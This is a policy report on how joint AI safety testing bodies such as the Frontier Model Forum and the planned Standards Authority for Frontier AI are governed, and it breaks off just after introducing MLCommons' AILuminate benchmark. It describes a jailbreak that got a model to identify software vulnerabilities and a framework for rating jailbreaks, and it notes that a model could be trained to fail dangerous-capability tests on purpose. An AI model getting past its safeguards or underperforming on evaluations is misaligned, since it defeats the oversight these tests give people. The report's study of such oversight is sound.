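# How Joint AI Safety Testing Bodies Are Governed: Committees, Speed and Accountability

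## What joint testing bodies are and what they decide

A joint testing body is an organisation through which several artificial intelligence (AI) developers choose, write, run or oversee safety evaluations together. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities, behaves unsafely or has safeguards that fail. Most of these developers are commercial rivals, but they send staff to the same committees to discuss how to test their products.

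The best-known of these bodies is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit funded by its members' fees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 with a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, but each body defines the term differently, and the FMF has changed its own definition. The founding announcement covered models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that excluded every model already on sale. For membership purposes, the FMF now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

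### From a test question to a release decision

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a simple example of a safety evaluation. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety published the 322-question test to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. In a typical question, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the model receives an account of an experiment, often with an image, and must work out what went wrong or what to do next. This knowledge is useful in medicine but could also help an attacker. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, and that score became the standard of comparison for models.

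Anthropic ran the VCT on its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, and the model scored 0.58. In the model's system card, a public document that accompanies each release, Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' 0.221 as notable.

The score was one of several results Anthropic considered before the release. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, against a mark of 0.80, and in a DNA-design test it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Outside experts also probed the model and rated its help. Anthropic compared all this evidence with two thresholds it had set itself. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could do this, but applied the matching protections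 anyway, including real-time automated filters and controls on who may bypass them. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns replacing the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that the model fell short because its original ideas were weak and it made mistakes only an expert would catch.

Getting from the number to a decision therefore takes judgment, which outsiders may find hard to follow. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it had not reached CB-2 but complained that nobody could tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The decision can also set different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company released that version in two forms in November 2026. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity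 safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is for organisations that apply for access.

### Why rivals test together

Developers largely write their own tests, so nobody can compare the results. Even a shared test needs shared rules for running it. The developer of a model called Beam ran only the text questions of the VCT and warned, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), against reading the result as a score on the full test. Scores also depend on small technical choices. When Anthropic updated its software for running the VCT, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the shifts meaningful, and for its own purposes that seems right, but they would matter if a common rule depended on a few hundredths of a point.

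Cost is a second motive, because it takes virologists to write and check good virology questions. The FMF's founders and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund to pay for research and new evaluations. That amount is four times the FMF's own operating revenue for the 2025 financial year, $3 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the VCT among the work the fund paid for. Members also pool expertise. Every two months, the FMF brought together biosafety experts from inside and outside the firms to discuss threats, evaluations and safeguards.

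Joint bodies can also help companies warn each other. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may well work on a rival's model, and the rival would want to know before an attacker finds out. In March 2025 the FMF's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

Developers also argue for a common minimum on competitive grounds. A company that spends weeks on testing can fall behind one that does not, and a shared minimum removes some of the advantage of skipping tests. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic see evolving industry practice, alongside government oversight, as a way to avoid a "race to the bottom". Meta belongs to the FMF, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on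 safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta would rather have each firm answer for its own products. Using different tests has some value, since developers that all rely on the same 322 questions will all miss whatever those questions leave out. But firms can use different tests without keeping them secret.

### Five decisions

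A joint body may decide up to five things: what to test, how to test it, who runs the test, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result.

When a joint testing body chooses what to test, it is deciding which dangers matter most. The FMF concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks. Testing bodies also need to revisit their choices, because a test that every model passes can no longer show which models need stronger safeguards. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another biology test, Beam's developer found that all 13 models it compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, far above an expert reference score of 31%. The top five were within one percentage point of each other. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA-design test for a different reason. It doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

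Deciding how to test means choosing the questions, the scoring method and the version of the model to test. A model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it could answer correctly. For that reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards against harmful answers. Another developer might test only the version that customers will use. Both choices are defensible, but the first measures the model's capability, while the second measures what a customer can get out of it.

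The tester may be the developer, an outside organisation or a government. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity, which indicates that OpenAI controlled access. By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but that leaves open who would choose the tester.

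Publishing full results is not always wise, since a detailed account of what a model can do with a virus might help someone who wants to cause harm. In March 2025 the FMF proposed dividing information from biological evaluations into three tiers: public, trusted experts only, and developer only.

Companies guard most closely the decision about how to respond to a bad result. Anthropic has its CB thresholds, and OpenAI has a separate scheme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes applying safeguards to that model because the company was treating it as "High capability" in biology and cybersecurity. Two members of the same forum can therefore run the same test, get the same score and respond differently. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' written policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision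 authority.

Most existing joint bodies decide only what to test and how, and much of what they produce on these questions is advice. By the end of July 2026, the *Publications* page of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and multilingual testing. The reporting tiers and the information-sharing agreement also cover who sees the results, though the FMF calls the tiers preliminary. Joint bodies probably focus on what to test and how because experts can agree on a good virology question without blocking anyone's product launch. An agreement on who tests, who is told and who must stop would take some control over a launch away from the company that built the model.

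### The bodies and their powers

The table sorts the main bodies by type. In the last row only, the members are governments. It belongs here because those governments test the same models.

| Type | Example | Members | Output | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forum | Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Briefs, technical reports, research grants, private warnings | None; each member decides for itself |
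| Benchmark consortium | MLCommons | Companies, academics and non-profits | Benchmarks: fixed sets of test questions with scoring rules | None |
| Specification foundation | Appia Foundation | 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens | Public specifications for assessing AI models and systems (in preparation) | None directly; customers may ask for proof of conformity |
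| Planned self-regulator | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; wider membership open | Planned standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not yet known |
| Government network | Governments in the 2023 Bletchley testing statement | Ten countries and the European Union | Planned common methods and exchange of results | None as a group; each government acts under its own law |

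Appia's influence is the easiest to underrate. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open technical projects, launched it in June 2026 to turn general international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. A supplier that has shown that a component meets the criteria can pass the evidence to firms that build on that component. Appia cannot stop a release, but a model without this evidence could be hard to sell if a bank or an insurer insists on it. That depends on the specifications being finished and on buyers caring about them.

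SAFA would be a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for that industry. Its founders hope to launch it by early 2027, but its enforcement powers remain undefined, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A White House accord of September 2026, described as voluntary in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), adds commitments by individual companies.

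The government row is based on the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments accepted responsibility for the overall framework, recognised a growing role in making sure external evaluations take place, and planned to share the outcomes where they safely could.

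### Boards, working groups and votes

Despite these differences, the bodies have much the same structure. The top committee is a governing board, which approves budgets, priorities and final documents. The FMF calls this its operating board and fills it with representatives of the member companies. A working group is a committee of member staff and experts that drafts technical work but usually cannot adopt it. The secretariat is the body's own paid staff, rather than people on loan from members. In the FMF, an executive director leads the secretariat.

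Voting rules determine how many opponents it takes to block a proposal. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no member maintains an objection. This is slightly weaker than unanimity, because a member who dislikes a text can let it through, but a single member can still block it. A supermajority rule requires a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. On a board of nine where everyone votes, a simple majority is five votes and a two-thirds majority is six, so four opponents can block a proposal under the two-thirds rule but not under a simple majority.

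The rest of this report examines three problems that follow from this way of working. One is delay. The FMF's founders made secure information-sharing a priority for their first year, but the members took twenty months from the launch to sign their agreement. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 in less than four months.

Another problem is that it may be unclear who has lead responsibility, the duty to see a task done and to answer for it. The US Commerce Department already tests frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that SAFA's planners had not settled whether SAFA would also run tests, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. If both test a model, each may assume the other has covered a particular danger.

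The third is rivalry between members. The companies that know the most about frontier models also stand to gain the most from a test that suits their own products or burdens a competitor's. Li reports that some people in the industry already fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source model developers, who might have to meet standards they had little part in writing.

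## Board seats, funding and control

A company's influence over a shared test depends on more than its vote. Suppose a joint testing body's staff want to commission a new virology test, and one member company fears its next model will get an alarming score. The company's director can vote against the project. If the rest of the board approves it anyway, the company can argue for a smaller budget, refuse to lend the virologists who would check the questions, or withhold the version of the model the test needs. If the company pays a large share of the body's costs, hinting that it might leave could be enough to stop the project.

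Control of the testing agenda therefore lies with whoever appoints the directors, sets the budget, hires the chief executive and supplies the staff. Boards meet occasionally and mostly vote on what the chief executive brings them. A chief executive whom the members can dismiss has a reason to drop proposals they would dislike before they reach the board, and outsiders will not see a vote against them. Borrowed staff are in a similar position, because an engineer on loan from a developer will usually go back there. Even without bad faith, people who work at the same few companies may worry about the same dangers and miss the same ones.

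### Member control at the Frontier Model Forum

At the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the member companies hold nearly all of these powers, through the operating board and their fees. The four founding companies announced the choice of executive director in the FMF's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The FMF also draws on its members' technical and operational expertise. Its legal form fits this arrangement, since it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations such as chambers of commerce. However, the FMF describes its work as a public benefit and says it does not lobby.

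Each member probably has less influence over the FMF through its money than through its expertise. If the FMF's $3 million of operating revenue in 2025 had come entirely from equal fees, each of the six members would have paid about $500,000, and any of them could easily cover another's share. But $3 million does not pay for many specialists at the wages AI companies offer, let alone for large-scale testing, so the FMF has to rely on its members' employees.

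Member control has advantages. Companies are more willing to discuss their weaknesses in a forum they control, and the people who know most about frontier models already work for them. The FMF was able to publish its first working-group paper, on red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), on the day it announced its executive director. The risks are also limited as long as the FMF only gives advice. Companies can ignore an FMF brief they dislike, and governments can write their own rules if they find the brief too weak. Member control would be harder to defend if regulators or courts began to treat FMF documents as the measure of responsible conduct. That could happen, since supporting the development of standards is one of the FMF's core mandates.

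The founders originally planned to give outsiders some influence through an advisory board. Their joint announcement in July 2023 said its members would come from a range of backgrounds and help guide the forum's strategy and priorities. More than three years later, the FMF's description of its governance mentions no such board, and the FMF does not seem to have explained publicly what became of the idea. The founders may never have appointed anyone, or a board may have met for a while and lapsed. An advisory board could not have overruled the companies, but it could have warned them if they were neglecting a danger.

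The FMF's power over its members is just as limited. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, the features that separate a supervised self-regulator from a voluntary group. Elon Musk's xAI never joined, and a member that disliked the board's decisions could leave.

### Nvidia's alliance and the neutral host

Control was less evenly shared in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip company Nvidia largely directed at first. Nvidia launched the alliance in July 2026 with a large group of cloud providers, security firms, model developers and open-source organisations. It develops shared tools for protecting AI systems, so it is not strictly a joint testing body, but it faced the same question about control. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that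 the technology publisher Alan Shimel argued early on that the project needed a single neutral home. By the beginning of September, Nvidia had moved it to the Linux Foundation, which had been a partner since the launch and also hosts the Appia Foundation.

Nvidia had a practical reason to give up some control. Many AI companies buy its chips, and some also design competing chips. They would be wary of contributing code and research to a project that Nvidia could steer towards its own products, so Vaughan-Nichols expects the move to make contributions easier.

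A neutral host makes it harder for the founder to change the rules alone, but Nvidia will still have a great deal of say over what the alliance builds if its engineers go on writing most of the code. Control also depends on how seats and votes are distributed, which can differ considerably between bodies described as "vendor-neutral". Sharing control is also easier for Nvidia than it would be for the founder of a testing body. Nvidia benefits when more companies adopt the alliance's security tools, and sharing control encourages them to do so. The founder of a testing body would be sharing control over tests that might delay its own products.

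### Hassabis's proposal

In 2026 several people proposed a stronger body than the FMF, and most of them modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he suggested a version for AI in April, and that Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing that the United States set up a standards body as a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight.

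The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not it was openly released, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Frontier Labs would be expected, among other things, to publish technical details, vet key personnel and fund enough safety research.

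Frontier labs would then share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would write the assessment procedures and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the procedures had proved effective, passing the assessment could become a condition of release in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

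Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every quarter at first, and dropping those that no longer distinguish between models. The body would begin by developing tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would build up enough expertise to write "held-out" tests, which the labs would not see in advance. His stated reason is overfitting, where a model does well on familiar questions without having the general ability they should measure. Held-out tests also guard against deliberate underperformance in tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer may want a low score. A company that knows the questions could train its model to refuse or fail those particular ones, making the model look safer than it is.

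The funding would come mostly from industry. Hassabis argues that the body needs a lot of money to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* adds that a private body can pay market wages, while a government agency is bound by public salary limits. That is a strong point because the same people could work for an AI developer. The article concedes that companies might capture such a body and use it for their own ends, but argues that they already exert enormous influence through opaque lobbying. A formal process would at least give the government and outsiders a defined role.

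Accounts of the proposed board differ in whether they specify an independent majority. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on an interview with Hassabis, describes a majority-independent board with Turing Award winners and other experts, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. In his essay, Hassabis writes only that the board "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which would allow a board with two independent experts and ten company executives. The independent majority is therefore best read as Hassabis's stated intention, since he has not published a rule that would guarantee it. He also leaves open who would appoint the directors and how long they would serve.

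The proposal won support from companies that the body would test. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed it within a day, and that Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Hassabis was running one of the labs the body would cover when he made the proposal. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August 2026 and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

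### How FINRA differs

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses securities professionals, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors (directors with no significant business ties to the brokerage industry) than industry governors. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms so that the biggest brokers cannot fill every industry seat.

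FINRA combines industry money with a board majority from outside the industry, as Hassabis wants. But it has other protections that an AI body would have to obtain separately. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so a firm cannot threaten to take its fees elsewhere. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, while a body for frontier AI might have three to six large contributors. If three companies shared its costs equally and one left, the body would lose a third of its income.

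The SEC provides another check. FINRA must generally submit its rule changes to the SEC, which can also change FINRA's rules itself. A public governor who loses an argument inside FINRA may therefore still have the SEC's support. This arrangement would be hard to copy exactly for AI, because an agency could hardly conduct a full review of every test that the body replaces each quarter, and publishing a secret test for comment would ruin it. The agency might have to approve the procedure for choosing tests and leave the questions to the body.

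Government supervision carries its own risk. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide. TechCentral asks what would stop an AI standards body from becoming an instrument of the administration. An independent board majority would have to be independent of the White House as well as the labs. TechCentral also notes that countries that use frontier models but don't build them would have no voice on the board Hassabis describes.

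### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies went ahead without the government part. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first detailed account of SAFA. The founders had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled. According to Li, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

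SAFA plans to support outside tests, set rules for incident reports, accredit auditors and specify what labs must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made. The last task could be among the most useful, because a promise to test "thoroughly" means little until someone defines what that requires. It is also delicate, because the founders would be helping to define their own promises.

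A working group has been discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Li lists four public figures:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

According to ETV Bharat, the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but the planners had not formally contacted everyone on the list. Judging by the names, the founders seem to want someone both parties in Washington will take seriously. Krishnan's views would also suit a private body. While still at the White House, he told the *Financial Times* that there would be no "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines.

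The two possible scientific advisers know the subject extremely well, but they also show how hard it is to find experts without connections. Beth Barnes founded METR, a non-profit that needs developers' cooperation to evaluate frontier models. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and also advises CAISI. An adviser with such ties can do useful work if the ties are public and someone else makes the decision. The same ties would be a more serious problem in a director voting on whether OpenAI's latest model had passed.

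The founders also benefit from starting first. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Its planners do not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but those companies could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. By then the founders might have chosen the chief executive, written the membership rules and defined a frontier model. Even with a full vote, a newcomer could join too late to influence the most important choices. Whether this happens depends on the membership rules, which the planners had not settled in September.

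As of 5 December 2026, no credible report showed that SAFA had launched or appointed anyone. It could still launch by early 2027, but the public had seen no charter, budget or list of directors. The White House accord was further along. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December its six signatories said they would each aim to have an independent committee of their own board review compliance by the end of January. Each company would thus review itself, through directors who owe it their duties, and could do so even if SAFA never opened.

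One person who had been involved in the FMF's work told The Information that they doubted another organisation would solve much, and that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. The FMF's missing advisory board somewhat supports that suspicion. But if SAFA did accredit auditors and define what the labs' promises require, it would do things the FMF does not.

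### Would an independent majority be enough?

If independent directors held a majority of seats, they could approve a test that every company opposed, dismiss a chief executive who avoided difficult subjects, and insist on recording their reasons. Their power would depend partly on the voting rule. On a board with five independent directors and four from member companies, the five can adopt a test by simple majority if they vote together. Under a two-thirds rule, the four company directors can block any decision by voting together, even though they are a minority.

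The rules would also need to define "independent". Axios mentions Turing Award winners as experts, but some of them have worked for large AI developers. Geoffrey Hinton spent a decade at Google, and Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. Past employment need not disqualify anyone, and barring everyone who had ever worked for a frontier lab would exclude much of the relevant knowledge. But the rules would have to deal with current pay, shares in a developer and recent consulting work, as well as the power to reappoint directors. A director whom the founders can quietly replace after two years has less freedom than one whom the other independent directors choose for a fixed term.

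Even a well-chosen board needs money to pay its staff, and critics already question who funds the outside evaluators that work with AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors whom the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI also tests frontier models, but the concern about selection is sound. The federation proposes a separate clearinghouse to provide funding and accreditation, so that an assessor would not depend on the company it assesses.

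A joint body could reduce its dependence on individual members while still taking industry money. Members could commit their fees several years ahead, with no refund if they left, or build a reserve large enough to cover the fees lost when a member leaves. A legal duty to pay would be stronger, but only a government can impose one. The aim is to prevent any company from cutting the budget while the body is examining its model. When there are few contributors, this probably matters more than whether the board has five or six independent directors.

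Access to the models is harder to secure. Under Hassabis's first stage, labs would share models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this makes 30 days the maximum, so a lab could hand over its model three days before launch and still comply. A board of distinguished scientists could do little about it. The board would also need the right to choose whether it tests a model with or without the usual safeguards. If the body runs secret tests on the developer's servers, it needs a reliable way to stop the developer from keeping the questions. Otherwise, it needs its own secure computers.

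Amodei offered one partial answer in September, when he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This is better than inviting them before each launch, because they can follow a model while the company is still building it. But Anthropic made this commitment on its own and could presumably withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

Independent directors also need company staff to speak freely. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but even the suspicion could discourage other employees from talking to a testing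 body. Getting companies to agree in advance to clear rules about what staff may tell the body would help more than adding another independent seat.

Some critics conclude that a private board should not make the final decisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that labs' expertise should inform the rules, but its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, and that a government authority must ultimately set the standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a process limited to companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Their objection is stronger against SAFA as planned than against Hassabis's original proposal, which includes federal supervision.

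The shortage of experts would remain under either arrangement. A new body, public or private, would need people who can write difficult questions about viruses or cyberattacks and tell whether a model's answer would work. Many of them work for the developers, and Hassabis's plan allows for this by starting with tests that the labs help to develop. An independent board could reject a draft test or ask for a harder one, but without its own specialists it would be less likely to notice a danger missing from the draft.

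## How a shared test is drafted and approved

The people who draft a shared test make most of the important choices before a board votes on it. A proposal can go through eight steps between the first suggestion and a developer's use of the finished test. Few bodies use all eight, and some change the order.

| Step | What goes in | Who can block it | What comes out | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
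| Suggestion | An incident, a gap in existing tests or a company's own draft | Whoever sets the agenda | A task for a working group | Often nothing public |
| Working-group draft | Expert knowledge and companies' existing methods | Any member, under a consensus rule | Draft questions or scoring rules | Old drafts and minutes, usually private |
| Trial | The draft and some models or cases to try it on | A developer that withholds its model | Scores, and disagreements between assessors | A trial version, if the body releases one |
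| Company review | The draft, with advice from security staff and lawyers | Each company, if the body needs its consent | Requested changes, approval or refusal | Private comments |
| Committee or board vote | The final draft | Enough opponents under the voting rule | Approval, or a return to the working group | A vote count, rarely public |
| Public comment | A public draft | Nobody outside the body | Objections and suggestions | The comments, if the body publishes them |
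| Publication | The final text | The body's leadership | A numbered version | The document and its date |
| Adoption | The published version | Each developer | Changes to its tests or release rules | Company policies and system cards |

A company that dislikes a proposal therefore has several chances to stop it, and if it can't, it can decline to use the test. Most objections stay private, so when a published test has a gap, outsiders usually can't tell whether the drafters missed the problem or one company kept it out of the test.

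### The FMF's jailbreak framework

In early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and the framework is a method for rating how much risk one creates when attackers could use it for cyberattacks. According to the FMF's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, companies without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and fix minor problems before serious ones.

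The FMF did not say when work began, but the public record starts in June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government became aware of their report and imposed the export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and judged the jailbreak minor. The industry had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced that it had started to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models for cyber defence.

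Anthropic published an early draft within days, Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Its four criteria closely match the FMF's, under slightly different names. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* noted the strong resemblance but could not confirm that one came from the other. The two are probably connected, since Anthropic and the three partners it named all belong to the FMF. If so, work began in June 2026 at the latest, and version 1.0 took a little over four months.

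Assessors give each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 in four categories:

- **Capability gain** is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools. A 3 means the attacker gets roughly what the model could do with no safeguards.
- **Capability scope** is the range of tasks it works for. A jailbreak that works for a single action or target scores 0, and one that works across unrelated kinds of attack scores 3.
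- **Ease of deployment** is how little skill and effort it takes to use. A jailbreak that needs an expert to steer the model throughout scores 0.
- **Ease of discovery** is how easily an attacker can find the technique. If anyone can look it up, it scores 3.

The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how much the other scores can change the rating.

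Anthropic had a stake in that choice. In its July draft, it proposed putting any jailbreak with no capability gain in the lowest class, whatever its other features. If Anthropic's tests were right, that class would have included the jailbreak that had just cost it more than two weeks of sales. The rule is still sensible, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new is less urgent than one that does. But a company that writes the first draft can build in its own view of a recent dispute, and later reviewers may correct the details without questioning the approach. Amazon's involvement was a useful check, since its researchers had reported the jailbreak.

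Capability gain may also be the hardest category to score consistently. Anthropic illustrated the problem with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw. Assessors therefore have to know what attackers can already get elsewhere. An assessor who knows of a tool on a criminal market may give a 0, while a colleague who has never heard of the tool gives a 2.

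The FMF plans to check this by testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The percentage of cases on which they agree can overstate their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. If two assessors each rated 80% of jailbreaks low-risk and 20% high-risk at random, they would still agree on 68% of cases (64% where both said low and 4% where both said high). Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two assessors agreed on 84% of cases, kappa would be 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The FMF has not said which measure it will use.

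Two assessors can agree on a rating and both be wrong, so the FMF also plans to check whether different ratings reflect real differences in risk. This is harder than measuring agreement because serious attacks using jailbreaks are rare and companies may not hear about them. The FMF could start by asking security experts who have not seen the ratings to rank the same jailbreaks by expected harm.

Less is known about how the member companies approved version 1.0. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes expert review of all cyber material before publication, partly to avoid releasing dangerous details, but gives no voting rule. Five of the six members, all but Meta, supplied statements for the launch. Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed to the framework, and Anthropic thanked security experts across the member companies. Meta may have objected, stayed out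 of the work or just not sent a statement. Outsiders would at least know whether the FMF had needed Meta's consent if it had published a voting rule.

The FMF invited public comment after the companies had settled on a text. Anyone can email comments until 21 December 2026, about six weeks after the release. The FMF will then review them "in consultation with our members" and put what it considers relevant into an updated version. It has not promised to publish the comments or explain why it rejects any. US federal agencies generally have to answer significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court can strike down the rule if they don't. The comparison is limited because the FMF's framework is not binding. Even so, publishing a short list of the main objections and the FMF's replies would take little work and would let outsiders see whether commenting made any difference.

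The members have agreed least on adoption. In June, Anthropic wanted the shared framework to cover how developers should respond to a jailbreak as well as how to rate it. The FMF's announcement describes only a rating method. Anthropic has said that it would begin deploying preliminary protections immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, but it made that commitment only for itself, under its own draft.

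The Frontier Model Forum's earlier work on cyberattacks left a similar gap. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), which drew on discussions among the members' experts, found broad agreement on two dangers: models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. It printed the companies' thresholds side by side. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, while one of Meta's describes the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. The report acknowledged that developers still have to judge what counts as "significant" help. Consensus documents often end this way, with the companies publishing what they agree on and leaving the rest as an open question. A shared jailbreak rating could narrow the disagreement.

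### AILuminate's trial version and hidden prompts

MLCommons ran a public trial before it released a full version of its AILuminate benchmark. AILuminate tests how a chatbot responds to requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. Each system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

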